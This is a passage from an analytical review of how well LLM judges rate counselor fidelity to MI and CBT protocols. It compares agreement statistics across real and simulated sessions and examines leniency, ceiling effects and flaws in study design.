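J is the standard deviation of the judge's scores across the N unrated sessions, and D is the standard deviation of the difference between the expert's and judge's scores across the n rated ones. With 288 unrated and 30 rated sessions, the second term is usually much larger than the first. If J is 12 points and D is 10, the margin is 3.8 points, so the program's true rate is probably between 74% and 82%.

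The experts' 30 ratings alone, with the same spread of 12 points, would give a margin of 4.3, so the judge's 288 extra ratings have added rather little. If D were 5 points, the margin would shrink to 2.3, but if D were 15, it would grow to 5.5, and the clinic would do better to use the experts' ratings alone. The judge's usefulness here depends on how steady its error is from session to session, so a judge that is always exactly 8 points too strict would be ideal for this purpose.

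The correction was only −1 percentage point for the chosen Qwen setup and −16 to −18 points for the smaller Gemma when it rated six items at a time (negative means the judge was too lenient). But the researchers chose the Qwen setup partly for its small correction, which they measured on the same 30 sessions, so the correction could well be larger on other sessions. Even with a correction near zero, a kappa of 0.46 means the judge must have made many errors in both directions that canceled out in the average.

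For the same reason, the method can't correct the score of a single session. A supervisor who added 8 points to every therapist's score in the example would get the program's average right but still misjudge many of the therapists. The correction also applies only to sessions like those the experts sampled. A clinic that has different clients or switches to another model needs a new sample.

### Would a topic detector pass the same tests?

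Pillai and colleagues then tried the judge on 102 sessions that no expert had rated, taken from a separate trial. They used a known-groups test, which checks whether scores differ between two groups that ought to differ. Thirteen participants received CBT and nine received supportive contact, the comparison treatment. One therapist, who had not worked in the first trial, treated both groups, so a difference in scores couldn't come from differences between therapists.

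The judge gave the CBT sessions higher average scores on all five of the scale's specific CBT skills. The difference was statistically significant for key cognitions, choice of interventions, homework and social skills training, but not for guided discovery.

A second test used the treatment manual, which schedules social skills training for weeks 7 and 8. The judge's average score for that category was 1.30 out of 6 in the first six weeks and about 3.22 in the last two. Pillai and colleagues conclude from the two tests that the ratings reflect real clinical signal.

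They probably do, but the signal could be quite crude. A program that only detected topics would probably pass both tests. It could count words such as "homework", "thoughts" and "role play", which a therapist has much less reason to use in supportive contact than in CBT. It would also find more talk of role plays in the weeks when the manual calls for them. But it would not measure whether the therapist reviewed the homework properly or chose the right thoughts to examine. The 32-word program that outperformed Flemotomos and colleagues' language-only networks shows how much vocabulary can predict even when every session is CBT.

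Guided discovery is hard to detect from topic because its items concern the purpose of the therapist's questions, such as examining an assumption or considering another explanation. On these items, the judge failed to separate the two groups and its agreement with experts was close to chance, as one would expect if it relied heavily on topic. Another possible explanation is that the therapist asked similar questions in both treatments. With only 22 participants, the test could also have missed a real difference.

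If the manual doesn't call for social skills training in weeks 1 to 6, the scale appears to give full marks to a therapist who leaves it out. The judge's average of 1.30 for those weeks suggests that it mostly recorded whether the training took place. The experts may have done the same, since the judge agreed with them best on this category. If so, the 0.57 for social skills training also depends partly on telling the last two weeks from the first six by their topic.

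Agreement on the other items in the 30 rated sessions is better evidence, because all of those sessions were CBT and the judge could not have matched the experts just by recognizing CBT. The correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 for homework, agenda and key cognitions suggest that the judge's ratings reflect more than the type of treatment, although a session with no mention of homework would still be easy to rate on that item. A more demanding known-groups test would compare CBT sessions that cover the same topics but that experts rate very differently.

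### Other language models on real recordings

A study from Kenya used a larger proprietary model and found weaker agreement. In *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models*, Lilan, Mochama and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 52 group sessions led by trained young adults in secondary schools. The model scored six aspects of fidelity from 1 to 7, using transcripts and measurements of pitch, pauses and turn-taking. Two supervisors from other regions rated the same sessions without seeing the model's scores, and the researchers used the average of their ratings as the reference.

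The ICCs between the judge and this average ranged from −0.06 to 0.20. The conditions were hard because speakers mixed English, Kiswahili and the slang Sheng, often in noisy rooms, and the speech recognition had a word error rate of 34% on test recordings. The human scores were also bunched near the top of the scale, averaging 5.93 overall, which tends to lower an ICC.

Lilan and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC2, an agreement coefficient that is more reliable when most scores are similar. AC2 between the judge and the supervisors was 0.69 to 0.76 on three aspects: whether the leader used the right material for the session, led the group skillfully and kept out unrelated material. Between the two human raters, it was only 0.42 to 0.60. Together, the two statistics suggest that the judge's scores on these aspects were usually close to the supervisors' but did little to distinguish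 better sessions from worse ones. Such scores may be enough to describe a program as a whole, but they would do little to help a supervisor find the leaders who need help.

The judge did worst on required content, such as explaining confidentiality and its exceptions, where one might expect software to do best. Its scores for this content were about 3.5 standard deviations lower than the supervisors', while its scores for skill were 0.9 standard deviations higher. Lilan and colleagues attribute the low scores to the prompt and the model's interpretation of the rubric. Transcription errors may have contributed, because a garbled explanation of confidentiality looks much like a missing one.

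Required steps were difficult to rate in an American study too. In *Assessing Mental Health Counseling Interventions with LLMs*, Naher, Langfus and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 whether trainers had covered scripted material in recorded meetings. The trainers were research staff teaching school clinicians to run groups for parents of children with ADHD, and no clients were present. The models disagreed with the human ratings on roughly 30% to 35% of items. Some of the false "yes" answers were based on a passing mention of the topic, such as a casual reference to "consequences", when the trainers had left out core parts of the script.

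The models were far more consistent with themselves. Across three runs, GPT-4o gave matching answers 93% of the time and Gemini 97%. When Gemini's answers differed, the cause could be a real ambiguity. In one case, the trainers had covered the main ideas but left out a question that the script told leaders to ask parents. One run answered "no" because of such omissions, while the other two answered "yes", as the human rater had, because most of the content was there.

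Judging whether a counselor completed a step is therefore harder than it looks, because someone must decide how much of the step is enough. The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too strict about required content in Kenya, the models in the American study were sometimes too lenient about coverage, and the larger Gemma was lenient on the psychosis scale. A developer can't assume that language models generally score too high and subtract a standard amount to correct for it.

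Across the studies, both classifiers and language models also had more trouble detecting the purpose of a question or reflection than its form. Pellemans and colleagues' classifier identified closed questions well, and Atkins and colleagues' came fairly close to people on the share of open ones. Both tasks depend largely on the form of a sentence. Rating guided discovery depends on the purpose of the question, and Qwen did hardly better than chance at it. Reflections followed the same pattern, with Pellemans and colleagues' classifier reaching an F1 score of 0.76 for neutral or negative reflections but 0.51 for those that encourage a client to talk about change. None of these comparisons is exact, since the studies used different statistics.

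Some studies report better agreement on the relationship between therapist and client. *Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.66 with human ratings of empathy, rapport, clients' emotions and similar qualities in real transcripts. *Artificial Authority*, a review, describes a study of 859 text counseling sessions in which GPT-4 reached a correlation of about 0.50 on the working alliance (the bond between counselor and client and their agreement on goals and tasks). Detailed scoring guidelines raised the models' average correlations by about 24%. These results are useful, but a session can have a strong alliance without adhering closely to any protocol.

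Giving a judge more than a written rubric can also improve its agreement with human ratings. Mazhar, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters!!*, used therapists' utterances from 167 counseling dialogues. Annotators had rated the utterances on six general principles, such as warmth and respect for autonomy. Qwen3 alone had an F1 score of 38.6%, while a system that combined it with similar rated examples, written explanations and training on the ratings reached 63.3%. But the developer again needs a large set of human ratings, which an LLM judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

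All these figures describe particular models, and models have improved quickly. The Kenyan team ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-2025, and GPT-4o is older. Current frontier models may do considerably better on the same recordings, particularly where the older ones misread a rubric, but they can't recover speech that the transcription software missed.

Models can agree with each other when experts don't, so checking a judge against a second model can mislead. Pillai and colleagues also had the chosen Qwen setup write two versions of feedback for therapists, and asked which was more useful in practice. Two language models agreed moderately (kappa 0.48), while three clinicians hardly agreed (0.15). *Rolling With Resistance* (2026) reports a wider gap for single counselor replies taken from a public MI collection or written by models. Two automated judges had a weighted kappa of 0.73 on whether a reply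 kept the conversation directed at its goal, while three trained coders averaged 0.13.

Naher and colleagues suggest that models may agree because they have similar designs and overlapping training data, although in their study GPT-4o and Gemini agreed only modestly beyond chance. Two models that learned the same idea of good counseling can also make the same mistakes, and only comparing their ratings with those of people who know the protocol would reveal them.

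## Why do some studies of simulated sessions report near-perfect agreement?

On real CBT recordings, the judge that Pillai and colleagues chose had a kappa of 0.46 with experts. In August 2026, Kamaleddin and colleagues reported ICCs of 0.959 for MI and 0.934 for CBT between an LLM judge and the average of 16 human raters. The judge seemed to outperform the individual raters, whose single-rater ICCs were 0.866 and 0.769. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight model, so greater capability probably doesn't explain the near-perfect agreement. The sessions, the raters and the way the researchers calculated agreement explain much more of it.

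Kamaleddin and colleagues simulated both sides of each session, using one copy of GPT-4.1-mini as the counselor and another as the client for ten exchanges. They created 133 clients for MI and adapted 102 from published psychiatric cases for CBT. Each client met a novice, an intermediate and an expert counselor, which differed only in their prompts. They prompted the novice to be directive, reflect little and give advice too early, and the expert to listen reflectively, support the client's autonomy and agree on an agenda. The judge scored each transcript on nine MI items (1 to 5) or the 11 CTRS items (0 to 6).

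| Counselor's prompt | Judge's average for MI | Judge's average for CBT |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| Intermediate | 1.75 | 2.18 |
| Expert | 3.57 | 4.38 |

This is a sensible minimum test, because a judge that couldn't tell these counselors apart would be useless. But the prompts describe much the same behaviors as the rubrics, so the result mostly shows that one model can act out described behaviors and another can recognize them.

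Real counselors also differ less than the simulated ones did. Over 11 items, the CBT averages correspond to CTRS totals of about 9, 24 and 48. The difference between the simulated novice and expert is about twice the difference between the Philadelphia program's therapists' scores before training and at follow-up, although different raters scored the two groups.

Kamaleddin and colleagues also added written feedback from another model to the novice's prompt and reran the sessions. The average rose from 1.18 to 1.44 for MI and from 0.83 to 1.01 for CBT. They acknowledge that this may only mean the model followed the extra instructions.

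### How the choice of sessions raised the ICC

For the comparison with people, Kamaleddin and colleagues selected ten MI sessions and ten CBT sessions. The main text of the paper doesn't explain how they selected them or how many came from each skill level. But we can estimate how varied the ratings were. With two sets of scores, the absolute-agreement ICC is approximately:

ICC = S² / (S² + D²/2)

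S is the standard deviation of the variation that the two sets share, and D is the typical difference between them (the root mean square error). D was 0.49 for MI and 0.765 for CBT, so S must have been about 1.7 for MI and 2.0 for CBT. If the MI ratings had been spread evenly across all five scores, their standard deviation would have been only 1.4, so they must have bunched toward the two ends of the scale.

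The table shows what the ICCs would be if the judge's typical error stayed the same but the ratings varied less.

| Standard deviation of the ratings | ICC for MI | ICC for CBT |
|---|---|---|
| As in the study (1.7 for MI, 2.0 for CBT) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

These figures are calculated, and the judge's errors might be larger or smaller on sessions that are more alike. Still, a judge with the same accuracy in both settings could show near-perfect agreement on the simulated sessions and mediocre agreement at a clinic where most counselors are fairly good.

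*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports the reverse case, in which experienced assessors rated six counseling sessions that varied so little that Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.24, even though 94% of their paired scores were within one point of each other. In Kamaleddin and colleagues' study, the 16 raters' scores for a single CBT item had an average standard deviation of a full point, yet their ICC was 0.77.

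Pooling the items also raised the coefficient. Kamaleddin and colleagues treated every item in every session as a separate case, which turned ten sessions into 90 cases for MI and 110 for CBT. Suppose that in five weak sessions half the items deserve a 1 and half a 2, and in five strong sessions half deserve a 4 and half a 5. A judge that gave every item a 1 in the weak sessions and a 5 in the strong ones would have an ICC of about 0.92, even though it never distinguished between items within the same session.

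Kamaleddin and colleagues' judge may well have done more than that, but a pooled ICC can't show it. *TherapyGym* (2026) also used simulated dialogues, but correlated a judge's scores with experts' separately for each CTRS item. It reports an average correlation of 0.56. Ten sessions are too few for a useful estimate on each item. The published confidence interval for MI, 0.940 to 0.973, is also probably too narrow, because it treats the 90 cases as independent.

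### Who the judge agreed with

The judge's apparent lead over the human raters comes largely from averaging, because the mean of 16 raters contains almost no random error. Kamaleddin and colleagues also make the fairer comparison by calculating how well each person agreed with the mean of the other 15.

| | MI | CBT |
|---|---|---|
| One person with another | 0.866 | 0.769 |
| One person with the mean of the other 15 (median) | 0.944 | 0.877 |
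| Judge with the mean of all 16 | 0.959 | 0.934 |

On this comparison, the judge was about as close to the panel as a typical member for MI and somewhat closer for CBT.

However, 13 of the panel's 16 members were crowd workers from the recruitment site Prolific, who had to have English as their first language. The other three were physicians with a median of five years' experience of MI and CBT. Nobody had trained to a set standard on the rating instruments. Since crowd workers supplied 81% of the average, the judge's agreement with it is mainly agreement with lay opinion. Kamaleddin and colleagues call the panel a "pragmatic" benchmark and want later studies to use trained, calibrated coders.

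Lay ratings can differ a good deal from expert ratings. When Chi and colleagues compared them on three qualities of chatbots' emotional support, the kappa between the average lay and average expert ratings was 0.41 to 0.53. Their two LLM judges came closer to the experts, at 0.63 to 0.72. A judge can therefore be better than the lay raters used as its benchmark, but this can't be detected in a study that has only lay ratings for comparison.

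On CBT, the mostly untrained crowd workers had an ICC of 0.77 for the simulated sessions, while the six CBT tutors in Roth and colleagues' study had an ICC of 0.42 for real trainees' sessions. Crowd workers are unlikely to be better raters than CBT tutors. More likely, the simulated counselors differed so plainly that raters hardly needed expertise.

### What simulated sessions leave out

Simulated sessions may also lack some features that make real ones hard to rate. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sets of counseling conversations. One set contained real chats between trained peer supporters and people seeking help, two were partly real or acted, and language models had written the other seven. The researchers used a language model to label the client's emotion and the counselor's strategy in each turn. In the real chats, no strategy made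 up more than 24% of the counselor's turns. In one of the simulated sets, questions and suggestions together made up 94%.

Gong and colleagues also measured how much the counselor's behavior reveals about the client's next reaction. They used conditional mutual information:

I(X; Y′ | Y)

X is the counselor's strategy, Y is the client's current level of distress (low, medium or high) and Y′ is the level in the client's next turn. The value is zero if knowing X adds nothing to a prediction of Y′ from Y. After an adjustment for the stage of the conversation, the value was 0.039 bits in the real chats and 0.007 in conversations that GPT-4o wrote. Explicitly telling GPT-4o to make each turn respond to the last raised it only to 0.013. The researchers repeated the experiment with three newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and each closed less than 15% of the gap.

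Many simulated clients seem to recover on a schedule, more or less regardless of what the counselor does. Jha and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated clients were unrealistically agreeable. This matters for testing a judge because competence depends on timing. A real client who gets advice too early may go quiet or argue, and a good rater takes that into account. Longer sessions wouldn't necessarily help, since Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *CALM-IT* that language models tend to drift off course over long counseling dialogues.

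Some of the difference may come from the type of conversation, because the real chats were peer support and followed neither MI nor CBT. Kamaleddin and colleagues did not compare their simulated sessions with real ones, so the size of the gap in their study is unknown.

### Quality labels from video titles

Kamaleddin and colleagues also tested their judge on conversations between people, using AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcripts of MI demonstration videos. Of these, 110 are labeled high quality and 23 low quality. The researchers counted the judge's scores of 1 or 2 as "low" and anything above as "high", and these ratings matched the labels for 91.7% of transcripts.

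A program that always answered "high" would be right 82.7% of the time, because 110 of the 133 sessions were high-quality. The published figures imply that the judge correctly rated 104 of those 110 sessions and 18 of the 23 low-quality ones, which gives a kappa of about 0.72. That is good agreement, but the judge still rated five low-quality sessions as high.

The labels are crude. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) explains that the dataset's creators searched YouTube and Vimeo for phrases such as "good motivational interviewing" and "bad MI counselling", then labeled each video from its title, description and narration. They argue that the labels are reliable because MI professionals had posted the videos. The labels probably do show what each video was meant to demonstrate, but nobody rated the sessions for quality,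 and there is no middle category for the ordinary, uneven sessions that supervisors most often assess.

People who film a bad example for teaching want viewers to notice its faults. *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) describes the participants in AnnoMI's videos as actors. Reflections make up 28% of the therapist's utterances in the high-quality sessions and 7% in the low-quality ones, while information and advice make up 11% and 33%, respectively. The high-quality sessions are also longer, averaging about 80 utterances compared with about 37. A program that counted only reflections or lines could probably sort many of the transcripts correctly. Kamaleddin and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini's training data may also have included the transcripts.

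The labels are easy to mistake for expert ratings because ten experienced MI practitioners coded AnnoMI's individual utterances. They did not rate the overall quality of the sessions, but *Rolling With Resistance* calls the sessions "expert-rated". Kamaleddin, Mirjalili and colleagues called the transcripts "expert-labeled" in the version of their paper submitted in February 2026, but the published version describes the labels as coarse and derived from metadata.

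### Two practice sessions with a simulated teenager

Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, used human counselors and far more qualified raters, and got much more mixed results. They studied a Colombian school program that uses a short MI conversation to reduce drinking and drug use. Certified counselors practiced the session in Spanish with a chatbot that played a teenager. The researchers picked two typical transcripts from a pool of ten, with 72 counselor messages in total. Two psychologists, each with more than five years' experience delivering the program, coded every message and filled in a 21-item checklist for each session, covering steps such as explaining confidentiality and setting a start date for the plan. GPT-4.1 did the same from a prompt based on the coding manual.

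| Kappa for | Between the coders | Judge and coder 1 | Judge and coder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Affirmations | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Open questions | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Closed questions | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Simple reflections | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Complex reflections | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Checklist | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.67 |

On the most common codes, the judge agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed with each other. It recorded no complex reflections, so its kappa with each coder was zero for that code, even though it matched them on about 95% of messages. But coder 1 found only four complex reflections and coder 2 only three, and the agreement figures imply that they agreed on just two. If the judge had marked one of coder 2's three, its kappa with coder 2 would have been 0.49 instead of 0.00. Atkins and colleagues' classifier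 had trouble with complex reflections, and the zero kappas are consistent with that, but they are very weak evidence by themselves. The kappa of 0.79 for simple reflections is no stronger as evidence, since it depends on two messages that the judge and coder 2 both marked.

The checklist result looks more impressive, with a kappa of 0.67 between the judge and coder 2, compared with 0.53 between the two coders. Cardozo and colleagues suggest that the judge is about as reliable as a person on this task. However, its kappa with coder 1 was only 0.26, and the average of its two kappas is 0.47, slightly below the coders' 0.53.

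All three raters agreed on 28 of the 42 checklist ratings (21 per session). On the other 14, coder 1 disagreed with the other two eight times, the judge five times, and coder 2 once. The claim that the judge matched coder 2 better than coder 1 did therefore rests on eight ratings against five. If the two were equally good at matching coder 2, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than half the time, even if all the ratings were independent. The confidence intervals for the two kappas overlap widely, at 0.43 to 0.91 and 0.26 to 0.80.

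The 42 ratings can show that the judge did better than chance, but not whether it is better or worse than a trained coder. Because they come from only two sessions, they also provide almost no evidence of how it would do with other counselors. Cardozo and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn against using it to justify large-scale deployment.

In the second session, the judge was more lenient than either coder, which deserves a follow-up with more sessions. Coder 1 marked five steps as missing and coder 2 marked four, but the judge marked only one, so it must have credited at least three of the four steps that coder 2 considered missing. Adherence monitoring is mainly meant to find missing steps, and a judge can have a respectable kappa while overlooking most of them. The judge was not lenient in this way in the first session, where it credited 11 steps and the coders credited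 12 and 10.

### How these results compare with the rest of healthcare

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* reviews 134 studies published up to February 2026, before either of these two appeared. It compares 13 of them on correlation with experts, and the correlations range from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Kamaleddin and colleagues' judge had correlations of 0.969 and 0.948 with its panel, higher than any of the 13. The judge was a lightweight model and the panel was mostly crowd workers, so it makes sense to check whether the test explains the high correlations before crediting the judge.

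The review finds that correlations tend to be lower for open-ended counseling. For example, GPT-4o reached 0.48 when rating the safety of counseling responses. But the highest correlation, 0.94, also comes from a mental health task, in which a model rated one dimension of a psychosocial safety rubric. So the subject alone doesn't determine how well a judge will do. The review reports better agreement where the task is narrow and the criteria are explicit. Pillai and colleagues' 0.45 on real CBT sessions is near the bottom of the review's range, and their average of 0.26 within categories is below it.

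Cardozo and colleagues reported kappas instead of correlations. The review compares ten studies on kappa, with values from 0.59 to 0.88. The judge's checklist agreement with coder 2 is within that range, but its agreement with coder 1 is far below it. The review describes a similar split in a study of medical summaries, where a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

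## Do judges reward adherence or language that sounds adherent?

Averaging a judge's scores reduces random errors but not errors that consistently run in one direction, which may mean that the judge is responding to something other than adherence. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) found such errors in judges' ratings of 18 simulated Japanese counseling sessions. Language models played both the counselors and the clients, who had problems at work. Eight to ten counseling experts, from a panel of fifteen, rated each transcript from 1 to 5 on the MITI's four global scales and on overall quality.

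The 2025 version of the paper compared the experts with three LLM judges. On Cultivating Change Talk, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.09 points above the experts, o3 0.19 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.75. None of these differences was statistically significant, but Gemini's is too large to count as agreement with the experts. On overall quality, the judges' scores were 1.52 to 2.03 points higher than the experts'.

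In the 2025 tables for Softening Sustain Talk, Sonnet scored 1.74 points higher than the experts and Gemini 1.80 points higher. o3 scored 1.09 points higher, but this difference was not significant overall (p = 0.098) and was significant for only one of the three counselors. A full point is still a large gap on this scale, and it missed significance partly because the experts differed so much in severity. The text states that all three judges scored higher than the experts, which is less clear for o3 than for the other two.

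For the 2026 version, Kiuchi and colleagues ran four newer judges on the same sessions: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Better models closed some of the gaps, with Claude Opus 4.8 coming within 0.1 points of the experts' average on Cultivating Change Talk and Partnership. But all four still rated the sessions higher than the experts did on Softening Sustain Talk, by 0.93 to 1.50 points, and on overall quality, by 1.17 to 1.93.

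The judges in the 2025 version were not only lenient but also ranked the counselors differently, so subtracting a constant from their scores would not correct them. The table shows the overall scores derived from that version's statistical model for sessions with a woman in her twenties.

| Counselor | Experts | o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, one-line prompt | 2.4 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
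| GPT-4-turbo, structured method | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus, structured method | 3.3 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The experts clearly preferred GPT-4-turbo when it followed the structured method, while o3 and Sonnet preferred it with the one-line prompt. Gemini gave almost every session a 5, which left too little variation for Kiuchi and colleagues to calculate an ICC.

### Why the judges' scores were so high

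Kiuchi and colleagues suggest that the judges gave credit for polite, positive wording and the absence of obvious faults, while the experts marked counselors down for advising too early or asking too many questions. The published transcripts fit this explanation. With the one-line prompt, the counselor was instructed only to be supportive and encouraging. In one such session, it recommends that a man in his twenties contact his company's HR department without ever asking what outcome he wants. The rest is mostly thanks and encouragement, such as "I'm cheering for you wholeheartedly!" The structured method required two reflections before each question and as little advice as possible. The experts found GPT-4-turbo's reflections mechanical but still scored those sessions higher than the ones with the one-line prompt.

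The rubric may also be at fault. Kiuchi and colleagues wrote the overall scale themselves rather than taking it from the MITI. A 5 requires consistently accepting and empathetic responses, an open and genuine attitude, and evident belief in the client's strengths. Read literally, those criteria could give a 5 to a cheerful counselor who advises too early. The experts probably applied standards that the rubric leaves out, and they applied different ones, since the ICC for a single expert on this scale was only 0.11.

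Softening Sustain Talk is hard to score here because the simulated clients rarely argued for staying as they were. The experts complained that the clients accepted every suggestion and kept saying thank you. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 counselor models on simulated clients who did resist. The LLM judge gave general-purpose models the highest scores, and the paper attributes this to fluent replies that steered away from the resistance instead of working with it.

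In their written comments, the judges described many of the same problems as the experts, including superficial empathy, early advice and a lack of complex reflections, but they still gave high scores. So part of the problem may also be how the judges turn observations into scores, and a stricter description of each score might help.

### Changing the technique but keeping the tone

A researcher could test this more directly by editing a transcript to change technique and tone separately. Suppose the woman who drinks wine in the evenings has just said that it settles her worry, but that she snaps at her kids the next day. The researcher could write four versions of the counselor's reply.

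| Reply | Complex reflection | Warm wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you so much for telling me that. The wine settles the worry, and your kids get what's left of you." | Yes | Yes |
| "Thank you so much for telling me that. I'm really glad you came in today." | No | Yes |
| "The wine settles the worry, and your kids get what's left of you." | Yes | No |
| "Okay. Let's move on." | No | No |

A judge that measures reflective listening should score the first and third replies about equally, and above the other two. A judge that responds to warmth would prefer the first two. The researcher would make the same kind of change throughout a session and have trained coders confirm that nothing else had changed. This test is stricter than a known-groups test because the client and topic stay the same.

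Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set out the general form of this test. It requires two figures:

invariance = share of irrelevant edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same

sensitivity = share of relevant edits after which the judge's verdict changes

Invariance or sensitivity alone means little, because a judge that always gives the same answer has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and one that changes its answer after any edit has the reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall scores in Kiuchi and colleagues' study are close to constant. Whether an edit should change the score depends on the item. Removing the warm wording should change a rating of the counselor's warmth but not a count of reflections.

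Chen and colleagues applied the test to scientific claims. Seven judges rated whether a claim went beyond its evidence, and human annotators determined which edits should change the verdict. When the researchers set each judge's threshold so that it ignored at least 90% of the irrelevant edits, average invariance was 0.945 but average sensitivity was only 0.319. The judges were better at detecting edits that made a claim cover more situations than edits that made it more confident. If the same is true in counseling, it would affect MI coding, where a small change in force can change the correct code from Giving Information to Persuade.

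Nobody appears to have published this test for adherence to a counseling protocol. It is plausible that judges respond more to wording than to technique, but the evidence so far is indirect.

### A good ranking with the wrong scores

Badawi and colleagues collected much more data on leniency in MentalAlign-70k, a set of ratings of single replies to people seeking mental health support. It covers ten replies to each of 1,000 messages, one by a person and nine by language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. The table shows the range across the four judges for four of those qualities.

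| Quality | Consistency ICC | Absolute-agreement ICC | Judge's average minus experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.48 to 0.84 | +0.25 to +0.77 |
| Informativeness | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.68 to 0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 |
| Empathy | 0.84 to 0.91 | 0.29 to 0.50 | +0.58 to +0.82 |
| Safety | 0.26 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.60 | +0.12 to +0.25 |

The judges ranked the sources of the replies on empathy in much the same order as the experts did, but their scores were far too high to use with a pass mark. These ICCs are also for averages over 1,000 conversations, and the intervals for empathy are wide.

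Judges seem least lenient on safety, but the experts' average was already about 4.7, so a judge could exceed it by at most 0.3, and o4-mini covered most of that gap. This ceiling probably also contributes to the low ICCs, because nearly every source scored well on safety. Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges may lack the expertise to rate safety, which could be true, but these replies are a poor test of it.

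None of the seven qualities is adherence, but *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured it directly. Six language models wrote simulated MI dialogues, and two annotators with clinical psychology backgrounds rated 120 of them. The annotators agreed more closely on adherence to MI than on any other quality, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Yet their adherence ratings correlated at only 0.11 with those of one automated judge, GPT-5-Nano, and 0.17 with those of another, GLM-5. Neither correlation was significant. With 120 dialogues, the margin of error is about 0.18, so even the upper bound for GLM-5 is only about 0.34.

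Disagreement between the annotators can't explain such low correlations, since a perfect judge would be expected to reach almost 0.9. A ceiling effect explains part of the shortfall. The two judges' average adherence scores for dialogues written by GPT-5-Nano were 4.71 and 4.94 out of 5. Yet Meng and colleagues counted only 7% of the questions in these dialogues as open, compared with the 70% they take as the MI standard. This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because the dialogues met the standards for reflections and the counts depend on codes that GPT-5-Nano itself supplied. But it shows that a dialogue can earn a nearly perfect adherence score while apparently missing a basic target.

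The judges were better at rating whether the conversation made progress, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.54. Progress is visible in what the two speakers talk about, while adherence depends more on what the counselor is doing with each reply.

A judge can also give high scores and still put sets of sessions in the right order. In *Psy-Chronicle* (Gou, 2026), GPT-4o rated two sets of simulated counseling sessions on general qualities such as helpfulness and empathy, and gave them averages of 4.95 and 4.99 out of 5. Two human raters put the sets in the same order, at 4.74 and 4.80. But for individual sessions from the first set, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human raters was only 0.48 on these qualities and 0.57 on the working alliance. GPT-4o also gave those sessions an average of 4.90 per item on the CTRS, or about 54 out of 66, whereas human raters in Philadelphia gave therapists an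 average of 38.8 at follow-up.

### A correlation that length or authorship could produce

Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, compared an LLM judge with human experts using transcripts of real acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), a relative of CBT that helps people accept difficult thoughts and act on their values. The researchers took ten moments from the transcripts and paired the therapist's reply at each one with a reply by GPT-5.2. Eleven mental health professionals and the judge, o3-mini, rated both replies from 1 to 7 without knowing which was which.

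| | Experts | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, overall quality | 5.30 | 6.65 |
| Therapist, overall quality | 3.52 | 4.47 |
| GPT-5.2, consistent with ACT | 90% | 100% |
| Therapist, consistent with ACT | 38% | 40% |

The judge was lenient to both the therapists and GPT-5.2, and more so to GPT-5.2. The rank correlations between the judge and the experts on four aspects of quality were 0.72 to 0.86, and Kamber and colleagues conclude that the judge is a reliable guide to relative quality. But a judge could achieve correlations that high just by telling the two sources apart. If the experts scored all ten GPT-5.2 replies above all ten therapist replies, a judge that gave one score to every GPT-5.2 reply and a lower one to every therapist reply would have a rank correlation of 0.87. The researchers would have to calculate the correlation separately for each source to find out whether the judge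 can rank replies from the same source.

The judge came much closer to the experts' averages on the yes-or-no question about ACT than on the quality scales. But the answers to that question are a doubtful measure of adherence. The experts considered only 38% of the therapists' replies consistent with ACT, even though the therapists were delivering it in a study that found it highly effective. Most of the experts had little or no knowledge of ACT. A therapist also has a whole session in which to use a technique and may say very little at any one moment, whereas GPT-5.2 had instructions and excerpts from ACT manuals for each reply. A long reply that mentions acceptance and values may sound more like ACT than what an ACT therapist says.

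Reply length doesn't seem to explain most of the gap between the models' scores and the therapists'. Across 320 such moments, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the judge gave them 6.53 for overall quality, while the therapists' averaged 30 words and got 4.67. GPT-4.1-mini's replies averaged only 33 words but still got 6.23, so most of the gap remained at nearly the same average length. The comparison isn't perfect, because therapists' replies varied far more in length and many were probably much shorter than 30 words. Chen and colleagues also cite an audit of 21 judges that found almost no preference for longer answers. Padding replies without adding any technique would show whether a particular judge rewards length.

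### Does a judge favor its own model's text?

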